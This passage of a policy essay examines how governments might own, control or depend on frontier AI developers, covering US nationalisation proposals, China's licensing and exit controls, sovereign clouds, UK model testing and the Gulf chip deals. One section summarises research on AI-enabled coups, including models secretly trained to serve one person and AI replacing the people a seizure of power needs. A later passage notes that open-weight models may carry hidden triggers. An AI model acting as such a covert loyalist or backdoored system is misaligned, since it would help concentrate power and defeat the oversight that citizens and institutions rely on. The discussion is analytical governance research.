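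In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed adapting this arrangement to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Earlier writers had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as models. MacAskill and Hadshar consider both a poor fit because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than war or science.

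In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill thinks most of the benefit of such a project would come from giving it a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He also wants the project to keep major decisions open to revision where possible, as Intelsat's founders did with their temporary agreement.

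Intelsat's monopoly was easier to create than an AGI monopoly would be, and it did not last. Hardly anyone had a competing satellite business to give up in 1964, whereas an AGI project would have to absorb or shut down several very rich companies. It would also have to reach some arrangement with China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and later set up its own network with its allies. President Reagan decided in 1984 to allow private American competitors, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Intelsat also let its members run separate military satellites. A similar exemption for military AI would leave out many of the systems that rival governments fear most.

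### Two forecasts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would be involved in running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called the idea that officials would leave superintelligence to a start-up an "insane proposition". He expected developers to join more or less voluntarily, as defence contractors do, rather than have their companies seized. He also expected a few hundred of the most important researchers to move to a secure site.

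In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that full nationalisation was unlikely, and that officials would instead gradually add controls over security, deployment and management as their concerns grew.

Events up to December 2026 fit the second forecast better. Officials restricted early access to GPT-5.6, stopped Fable 5 with an export letter, and reportedly asked two developers to pause their cryptography research. The developers' ownership did not change, and their researchers stayed in company offices. The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not passed, and he was right that the US government would become alarmed about the strongest models. He was less accurate in expecting cooperation, since the Department of War spent much of the year removing one of the leading developers from its systems.

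"Soft nationalisation" is a slightly misleading name for these controls, because the state can lift them much more easily than it can return a company to private ownership. The export controls on Fable 5, for example, lasted 18 days.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both proposed public stakes in AI companies. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Trump said the shares could go to the American public. The government already held stakes in Intel and IBM, but in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, Stan (2026) found that no legal mechanism existed for the new ones.

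OpenAI then offered the Trump administration a 5% stake. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that talks were at an early stage and that Sam Altman considers a public stake the best way to share the gains from AI. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) puts the stake's value at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation in March. The stake would give officials very little control, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, sees the offer as a payment to avoid attack, and asks who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. The Intel documents make his view of the offer more credible, although nobody has published similar evidence about OpenAI.

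Senator Bernie Sanders sought government control of AI companies as well as money from them. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the companies, payable in stock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, his article on the plan, he wrote that the government would use its voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. Half the seats would let it block decisions but not impose them. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newsletter, reports that the tax would apply above $200 million in gross receipts from AI. These include receipts from data centres and computing infrastructure, so the tax would reach many companies that have never trained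 a frontier model.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column of 30 October (Ackerman 2026). Some readers took it as a call for a bailout, so he explained in a second version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing. He objected to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. He interpreted these thresholds as permission for any smaller harm. That is unfair, because California's SB 53 uses similar figures to define a catastrophe, and ordinary law still applies to lesser harms.

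Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a more measured case in May for nationalising parts of the industry. Adam Thierer opposed every form of nationalisation in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation; Cheng and Katzke define these terms differently. He argues that both replace competition with political choices about which companies and techniques deserve support.

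### The case for ownership and the objections

Baig and Annett begin with the dangers of advanced AI, which could disrupt banks and power grids or help someone design a lethal pathogen. In the summary given by Khanna (2026) in *Who should own AI?*, they add that states already control nuclear technology because it has both peaceful and destructive uses. Khanna replies that inspectors can guard uranium, whereas AI has already spread through open research and downloadable Chinese models. This is a good objection to nationalising AI as a whole, but a weaker one to nationalising the leading developers, whose weights are still secret. Khanna accepts that Baig and Annett's argument is strongest for these developers.

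Danger to the public justifies regulating AI companies before taking ownership of them, so supporters of public ownership have to explain why regulation would fail. A state that owns an AI developer must also judge the safety of its own product. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974 largely because of that conflict.

Another argument for public ownership is that the public helped create modern AI, since governments funded much of the research behind it and developers trained their models on what millions of people wrote. Baig and Annett suggest a dividend in return. But companies already pay taxes on what they earn from public research, and since 1980 American law has let universities keep patents on inventions that the government funded. Much of the training data also came from foreigners, who would get nothing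 from an American fund. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports giving the public a share of the money and offers little guidance on who should control the models.

The third premise is that the owners of a few companies could turn concentrated profit into political power. Public ownership would spread the profit, but it could concentrate power further by giving the president control of both the government and the models. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier shares Sanders's worry about concentration but comes to a "vastly different conclusion" about the remedy. Thierer would use broad taxes or general regulation instead. A tax also avoids a conflict of interest, since a government whose citizens receive AI dividends has a reason not to restrict the companies that pay them.

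Aschenbrenner's main argument was that start-ups could not protect their weights from Chinese spies and that the state could do better. Governments can offer guarded buildings, background checks and intelligence about attackers, but they also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, and in 2016 and 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Moving several developers' work into one project would leave fewer places to guard, but a single successful spy could then take all of it.

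Compensation is a serious obstacle to any takeover. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, normally at market value. At its March valuation, OpenAI alone would cost nearly as much as the United States spends on defence in a year. Ackerman wants to pay nothing and suggests using the Defense Production Act, but even the Act's lapsed requisitioning power required payment. Sanders would avoid a purchase by imposing a tax, which courts rarely treat as a taking. The companies would probably argue that this tax is in effect a taking, or that it is a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

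Even if a government paid full price for an AI company, it could lose the employees. When OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many leading researchers in the United States are also foreign citizens, who might not get a security clearance for a state project. Supporters of public ownership can cite the Manhattan Project, which recruited brilliant scientists, including many refugees, on modest pay. But it did so during a world war, and its scientists could not join a rival laboratory for several times the salary.

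### Public supercomputers

Governments can avoid these problems by building computers of their own. The largest public machines are much smaller than private ones. The times below assume that each processor performs about as well as an H100 in training and that the whole machine does nothing else:

| Machine | Location | AI processors | Power | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
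| El Capitan | California | About 44,000 | About 30 megawatts | 2 months |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 | About 16 megawatts | 4 months |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, England | 5,448 | About 5 megawatts | 18 months |

Amazon's gigawatt site at New Carlisle, if filled with H100s, could perform the same number of operations in about four days. The public machines also have other uses. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and hundreds of research groups share the other two.

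In January 2024 the United States began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public machines and on computing that companies donate. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a much larger system with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Solstice would have roughly five times El Capitan's capacity for AI, but the plan relies on investment from industry, so the government may have to share the system with companies.

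Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. That would bring it to about 110,000 H100 equivalents, less than 1 per cent of the world total in January 2026. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 to help build up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It expects private companies to invest in them too.

Public supercomputers can already train a useful model. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which they trained on 15 trillion tokens using a public supercomputer. Training took about 6 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, a sixteenth of the American threshold. Apertus was well behind the best private models, but a ministry could run it without any developer's permission.

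Serving such a model to a whole government takes far more computing than most public machines can spare, so public computing is more useful for research and testing private models. Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to the national machines for that reason. Nvidia and AMD supply the processors in all three machines in the table, so a government that owns a supercomputer still depends on American chip designers.

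## China's direct control and other countries' dependence

The Chinese government owns little of the companies that build China's leading models, but it has more legal power over them than the American government has over Anthropic or OpenAI. It decides which AI services the public may use, and it can stop a developer from buying foreign chips or selling itself to a foreign buyer. Most other governments lack this power over the developers they rely on, because those developers are in the United States or China.

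### Approval before launch

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, including nearly all chatbots, before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, runs the scheme. A developer tests its model against an official standard and submits the results. The regulator's provincial office then runs its own test by putting questions to the model, and the national office decides whether to register it.

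The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of sampled forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of questions it should answer. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. In a campaign that spring, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including some whose makers had skipped registration.

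The Chinese scheme is a mandatory licence, unlike the voluntary American scheme, but it mostly tests what a model says in public. It does not measure how well the model can hack and, like the American scheme, it excludes models that a company uses only internally.

### Small state shares

In 2021 a state fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes TikTok and the popular chatbot Doubao. The fund could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A single director cannot outvote the other two, but learns of the company's plans early and can warn them about what regulators will dislike. State investors later took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

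Such a warning matters because regulators can act against a company even if the state owns no shares in it. In November 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The next year they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. A developer aware of these actions will probably listen to the state's director even if the state holds few shares.

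### Chips, travel and sales abroad

Chinese officials usually control purchases of foreign chips through private guidance. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers were blocking Nvidia's H200. Two weeks later it reported that the government had approved imports of several hundred thousand H200s, mostly for three large internet companies. Private guidance lets officials reserve part of the market for Huawei and still give the leading developers some of the chips they need.

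Chinese officials have also limited travel. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had advised AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new rules that let the authorities stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving. If that account is right, officials now have formal power to block travel they had previously discouraged.

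The start-up Manus, which makes an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports, tried to leave China. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency then ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. The Financial Times reported that officials had barred two founders from leaving China during the review.

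Meta had said that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", but in August 2026 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus told some users it would delete everything they had created since the sale. The buyer was American and the seller was formally Singaporean, so China would have had trouble enforcing its order in either country's courts. But China had leverage over both companies, because Manus's founders were Chinese and Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China.

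By early July China also had new rules on overseas investment. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) explains that officials can now review transfers of technology and staff as well as money, including sending experts abroad or training foreigners there. A company that wanted to copy Manus's move would probably need permission first.

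On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they would ban or restrict. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Models with 2 trillion parameters or more could face restrictions, as could smaller ones with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. Foreign customers could still use Chinese AI through websites and cloud services, according to CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026). The American export letter of June did nearly the opposite by cutting off foreign users of two models whose weights Anthropic had never released.

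### Where Chinese developers can bargain

Developers have the most bargaining power when officials want a result that only the company can deliver. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, officials encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported that training runs on those chips kept failing, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. The government wanted a world-class Chinese model trained on Chinese chips, but it accepted one trained on Nvidia's.

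DeepSeek also kept control of its shares. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that when the company first raised outside money, in June 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself. Many had expected the state's main chip fund to lead the investment. By October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a round of nearly $16 billion. Liang's shares prevent other investors from outvoting him, but they don't protect him from government orders about chips or travel.

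Companies can also influence rules before they become final. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After companies objected, the final version called for "effective measures" to improve it. But this bargaining happens before a decision or in private. Anthropic could sue the Department of War and win in one of two courts, whereas a Chinese developer has little chance of persuading a court to overturn a national security order.

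### What sovereignty means for a country without a frontier developer

Governments elsewhere talk of "AI sovereignty", but the phrase covers three abilities that a country can have separately:

- Continuity: keeping a service running when a foreign company or government wants it to stop.
- Confidentiality: keeping data out of reach of foreign legal orders.
- Inspection: examining the model well enough to know what it can do and whether it is safe.

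A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has the first two and part of the third. If it instead uses Claude through an American cloud, it has none of them by right, though its suppliers may promise all three.

### The CLOUD Act

Worries about confidentiality centre on the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018. American investigators had served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin, and Microsoft had persuaded an appeals court that the warrant did not apply to data held in Ireland. The Act settled the question against Microsoft by requiring providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

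Even for foreign data, investigators using the Act normally need a warrant to read the contents of messages, which requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime. The provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the European Union does not. A provider in the EU can still ask a court to take European law into account, but success is less certain. Investigators could probably also demand stored prompts to a hosted model.

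In June 2025, a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

### Clouds labelled sovereign

American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry about this. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon's German subsidiaries run it separately from the company's other data centres, with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says these staff have a copy of the source code and could keep the service running if they lost contact with the rest of the company. This helps with continuity, but an American court could still decide that the parent company controls the data.

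S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence contractor Thales, sells Google's cloud software from French data centres. In December 2025 it received France's SecNumCloud certificate, whose rules cap non-European ownership at 24 per cent for any single shareholder and 39 per cent in total. Google would have a good argument that it does not control data held by S3NS. But S3NS depends on Google for software updates, and the US government could forbid Google to send them. Without them, the service would keep working for a while but become less secure each month.

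Customers can also encrypt their files with keys that the cloud company never holds. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model has to process a prompt in readable form. Some newer chips can hide data from the machine's operator during processing, though the customer then has to trust the chip's designer.

Neither arrangement lets a government inspect a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights secret wherever the model runs. A sovereign cloud also would not have kept Fable 5 available to European customers in June, because the Commerce Department's letter applied wherever the servers were.

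### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, largely because of its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. He sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, first. American companies generally may not provide services to a sanctioned person. In May, AP reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

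Many people then said that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it referred to a process that had led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both accounts, Khan lost the service and the court as a whole did not. It is unclear from either whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him, and how much choice the court had.

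The CLOUD Act was not involved, because nobody was asking for Khan's data. Storing his emails in Europe would not have helped, since the sanctions bound the company that provided the service. An American AI developer would probably have to cut off a sanctioned official in the same way. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. By then the United States had also sanctioned several judges. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told Le Monde that he had lost accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal.

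### The British testing request

Britain relies on American companies for the models its AI Security Institute tests. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute. Anthropic said that only a group of American organisations could use the model for now.

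Later that month, reports emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's account that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office, which had also helped to restrict GPT-5.6. A senior official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, explaining, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

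The White House changed its position within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access without upsetting the administration. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing before release would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

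His caution was justified. Britain had no treaty or contract to invoke, and regained access because Washington chose to restore it. The institute's skill probably helped, since American officials and developers also learn from its results. A country without comparable testers would have had less to offer.

### The European Union's measures

The EU has the strongest legal right to inspect, because the AI Office's powers also cover foreign developers. But the office cannot order a company to supply a model. Apple and Meta have delayed AI products in Europe while complaining about EU rules, and a frontier developer could do the same.

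The European Commission relies mostly on procurement to keep its services running and its data confidential. In October 2025 it invited bids for up to €180 million of sovereign cloud services over six years and published a framework for scoring them. The framework grades each service from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full control within the EU) on eight objectives, including protection from foreign law and control over the supply chain. Separate grades are more useful than a single "sovereign" label because a buyer can see whether a service protects data from foreign courts but would fail without American updates.

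The sums are small relative to the dependence they are meant to reduce. Amazon alone planned to spend €7.8 billion on its sovereign cloud in Germany. According to Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, European companies held about 15 per cent of Europe's cloud market in 2025, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent. The Commission also wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and has promised a Cloud and AI Development Act to help, but more data centres would not bring much independence if American companies operated them. Europe's best-known AI developer, Mistral of France, could offer an alternative to American models, but its models have trailed the best American ones and it trains them on Nvidia's chips.

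### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that he called the Manchester Compact. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to accept four principles. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
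- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments without their own testers. The Budget added £500 million for frontier model testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

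The third principle would have helped Britain in September, because the White House would have had to explain why an independent expert could not see a model, but it would not have forced anyone to supply the model. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The group includes the United States and China, so an agreement would cover the countries that matter most, but either could weaken the text. Britain itself joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Washington and Beijing have been negotiating a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, which gives some reason for hope.

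The plan also has a drawback at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Until that law is in place, the institute will have no legal right to test anything. A domestic law could at least make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain.

### The Gulf states' agreements with Washington

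Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have spent money to gain closer access to the American supply chain. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. OpenAI plans to use part of it. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

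The United States has allowed the chip exports gradually. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and G42 had removed Huawei equipment to satisfy American officials.

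In return, the Gulf states get large computing sites on their own land, which few other countries without a frontier developer can match. But American companies will operate most of the Abu Dhabi capacity and remain subject to the CLOUD Act. The US government can also block further chip shipments if it objects to how its partners use earlier ones. The sites' location is also a risk. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted cloud services in the region.

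### Relying on open weights

A government that cannot afford a data-centre campus can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025, after basing earlier versions on American models. Testers can inspect an open-weight model more easily than a closed one because they can run it as often as they like and examine its weights, but they usually cannot see its training data or rule out a hidden trigger.

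A ministry that downloads a model for free still has to pay for the hardware to run it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry would need at least 13 of them to hold one copy, and far more to serve a whole government. Nvidia makes those chips, so the ministry's ability to expand may still depend on an American export licence.

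A government can keep the models it already has, but its supply of new ones is less secure. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and if the October draft treats publishing weights as an export, developers might need permission to release the largest ones. If permission were refused, a country that relied on these models would be left with old versions while the rest of the world moved on to better ones. It could switch to smaller Chinese models or American open ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated that Amazon's Ergo, the best of the American ones, was about six months behind the leading closed models in early December. Many public services could probably tolerate that delay, but a cyber defence agency might not.

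## Who should have the final say

Countries that rely on foreign AI models mostly have to accept decisions made in Washington, Beijing or a developer's head office. In the United States, people spent much of 2026 arguing about which Americans should make those decisions. Their arguments were about democratic accountability, the developers' knowledge and conscience, concentrated power, commercial pressure and officials' competence.

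### Elected governments and the use of force

Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of a company. Decisions about war and public safety affect everyone, so people whom voters can remove should make them. A vendor should not have the power to forbid a lawful military use, because forbidding it makes part of such a decision. Thayer holds this view and wrote that "those most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war.

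Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reached a similar conclusion. Gruber (2026) quotes his argument that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, a company that insists on controlling its military use is building a potential rival to the armed forces. In his view, the government would then have to make Anthropic give way, remove Amodei or destroy the company. Gruber read this as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel called it "a full-throated case for fascism". According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson was describing how states behave and did not endorse what the department had done. But Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs* also calls Anthropic's position "intolerable", which sounds like a judgement, and an accurate description of how states behave would not show that they should behave that way.

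The premise about accountability is hard to dispute, but it supports Hegseth less than it may seem to. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and to fund them. The president commands them, and the courts decide whether either has broken the law. Hegseth was not elected, and Congress never voted on the memorandum in which he demanded any-lawful-use clauses. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued that people should at least have a chance to think about AI surveillance of Americans before the Pentagon demands it. Accountability is therefore a better argument for letting Congress set the limits and commanders choose operations within them.

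The word "lawful" also poses a difficulty, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, often in secret. From 2006 the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk with the approval of a secret court. The public learned of this in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court held that the statute the government had relied on did not authorise it.

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan according to the Hoover Institution, questions whether a vendor's limits are so unusual. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he notes that defence contracts routinely restrict where and how the military may use equipment. But he distinguishes between a fighter jet that the maker has not certified above a certain altitude and one that the maker forbids the air force to fly above it. Anthropic's terms felt to him more like the ban, and he thinks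 the military should probably not agree to such terms. Two administrations did agree to them, however. A vendor that states its terms openly takes a decision away from the government only if the government cannot buy something similar elsewhere.

### What developers know and may refuse

Anthropic defended itself with two arguments, one based on knowledge and the other on conscience. The first was that developers know best how their models fail, so they should be able to keep people from relying on them where they will fail. The second was that nobody should have to take part in something they think is seriously wrong, and that a company is a group of people who may refuse together. Amodei relied mainly on the argument from knowledge when he discussed autonomous weapons and on the argument from conscience when he discussed surveillance.

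Anthropic has seen more of Claude's mistakes than the Pentagon has. But the military knows more about the sensors, the weapons and the conditions in which soldiers would use the model, so neither can judge the model's reliability alone. The developer's knowledge justifies a warning or a certified limit, like the altitude limit on Ball's jet, but only until tests show that the model works. It does little to justify the ban on mass surveillance, because a model might carry out such surveillance very well.

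The ban on surveillance therefore depends on conscience. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, and even in wartime the United States has let some conscripts refuse to fight. But a conscientious objector decides only what he will do himself and cannot restrict the rest of the army. A company that declines to sell is in much the same position. A company that sells its model and then limits its use has more influence over the buyer. Thayer's best point is that such a company should not expect to become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Replacing Claude inside Maven takes months, so even a right to leave gives Anthropic some power. The government could reduce that power by requiring vendors to state their limits before signing and keep the service running during a handover, which Amodei more or less offered to do.

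### The danger of a single controller

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who seizes power needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. If AI could do enough of this work, someone who controlled the AI could manage without their consent. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. The argument applies to a president, a general or a chief executive.

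A recent case supports the premise about cooperation. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament got into the building and voted down the declaration within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. An AI system built to obey would have carried out the same orders without hesitation.

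So far, AI can only partly replace such people. It can do much of the work of analysts, hackers and clerks, but it cannot yet seize a parliament by force. Partial replacement could still be dangerous, because a programme of illegal surveillance would need fewer analysts, any of whom might tell a journalist.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether governments should merge the leading developers. A single project would have no competitor with the skill to expose its misconduct, less reason to sell its best systems to others, and closer ties to the US government. Its designers could add checks and balances, but these would be easier to abandon than competition because the project could survive without them. The paper's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good.

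The main reply is that several projects race one another and give thieves more places to steal model weights. Forethought accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. It is less sure about China, which might speed up in response and try harder to steal from the one remaining project.

Having several companies is also a weak check if one official can pressure them all. By May, eight had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for lawful use. Competition probably protects the public better against an ambitious executive at one developer than against an ambitious president.

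### Companies in a race

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board after it dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". A developer earns money as soon as it releases a model and loses customers if it waits. If the model causes a disaster, other people suffer much of the harm. A developer's own opinion that its model is safe is therefore not enough.

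The premises are sound, but they do not show that companies cannot judge risks. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills in November had judged their companies' internal models too unsafe to release, but lacked the authority to act on that judgement. Anthropic's leaders did postpone a model that month, so companies do not always yield to commercial pressure. Forethought adds that competition can improve safety when customers can tell which product is safer, though they rarely can with frontier models.

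Governments face competitive pressure, as AI companies do. An administration that wants to stay ahead of China has its own reasons to play down a danger, and it is harder to sue than a company. Commercial pressure on developers is therefore a much stronger argument for a check by someone independent of both the companies and the administration, such as a regulator or auditor, than for giving the White House the final say.

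### The skill and speed of officials

Ball complains that political leaders showed little understanding of their own actions in the dispute, let alone of the technology. Many developers and investors make a similar argument against regulation. They say that whoever judges a frontier model must understand it and decide before the model is out of date. In their view, government agencies pay too little to attract enough experts and decide too slowly, so they should leave the judgement to the companies.

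Britain's AI Security Institute is good evidence that a government can hire capable testers if it decides to. Officials can also move quickly. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, though it took too little care over whom the order would affect. But Congress is slow, and Ball calls the idea of passing a law "increasingly a joke".

The decision also requires more than expertise. Experts can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that danger the public should accept in return for faster medical research. Legislators settle similar questions about cars and medicines without being engineers or chemists.

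### Four test cases

**A company refuses a lawful order.** The government's case is strongest when Congress has clearly permitted a use and a developer still objects, but the government can usually get what it wants by changing suppliers. Ball thinks the Department of War should have cancelled Anthropic's contract and adopted a procurement rule that stopped contractors from accepting similar usage limits from their own suppliers. Forcing a company to comply is easier to defend if the need is urgent and no other supplier can meet it. The company should then be able to challenge the order in court, and its engineers should be free to resign. If the company loses, it should comply openly rather than secretly weaken the model.

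If an official demands an unlawful use of a company's AI, even Thayer's argument supports refusal, because he claims authority only over lawful operations. In practice, the company may not know what the official is doing, or may find it safer to go along. After the attacks of September 2001, some telephone companies helped the NSA conduct surveillance without the court approval Congress required. Qwest reportedly refused to hand over call records without a proper order. In 2008 Congress protected the cooperating companies from lawsuits, so they faced few consequences for complying.

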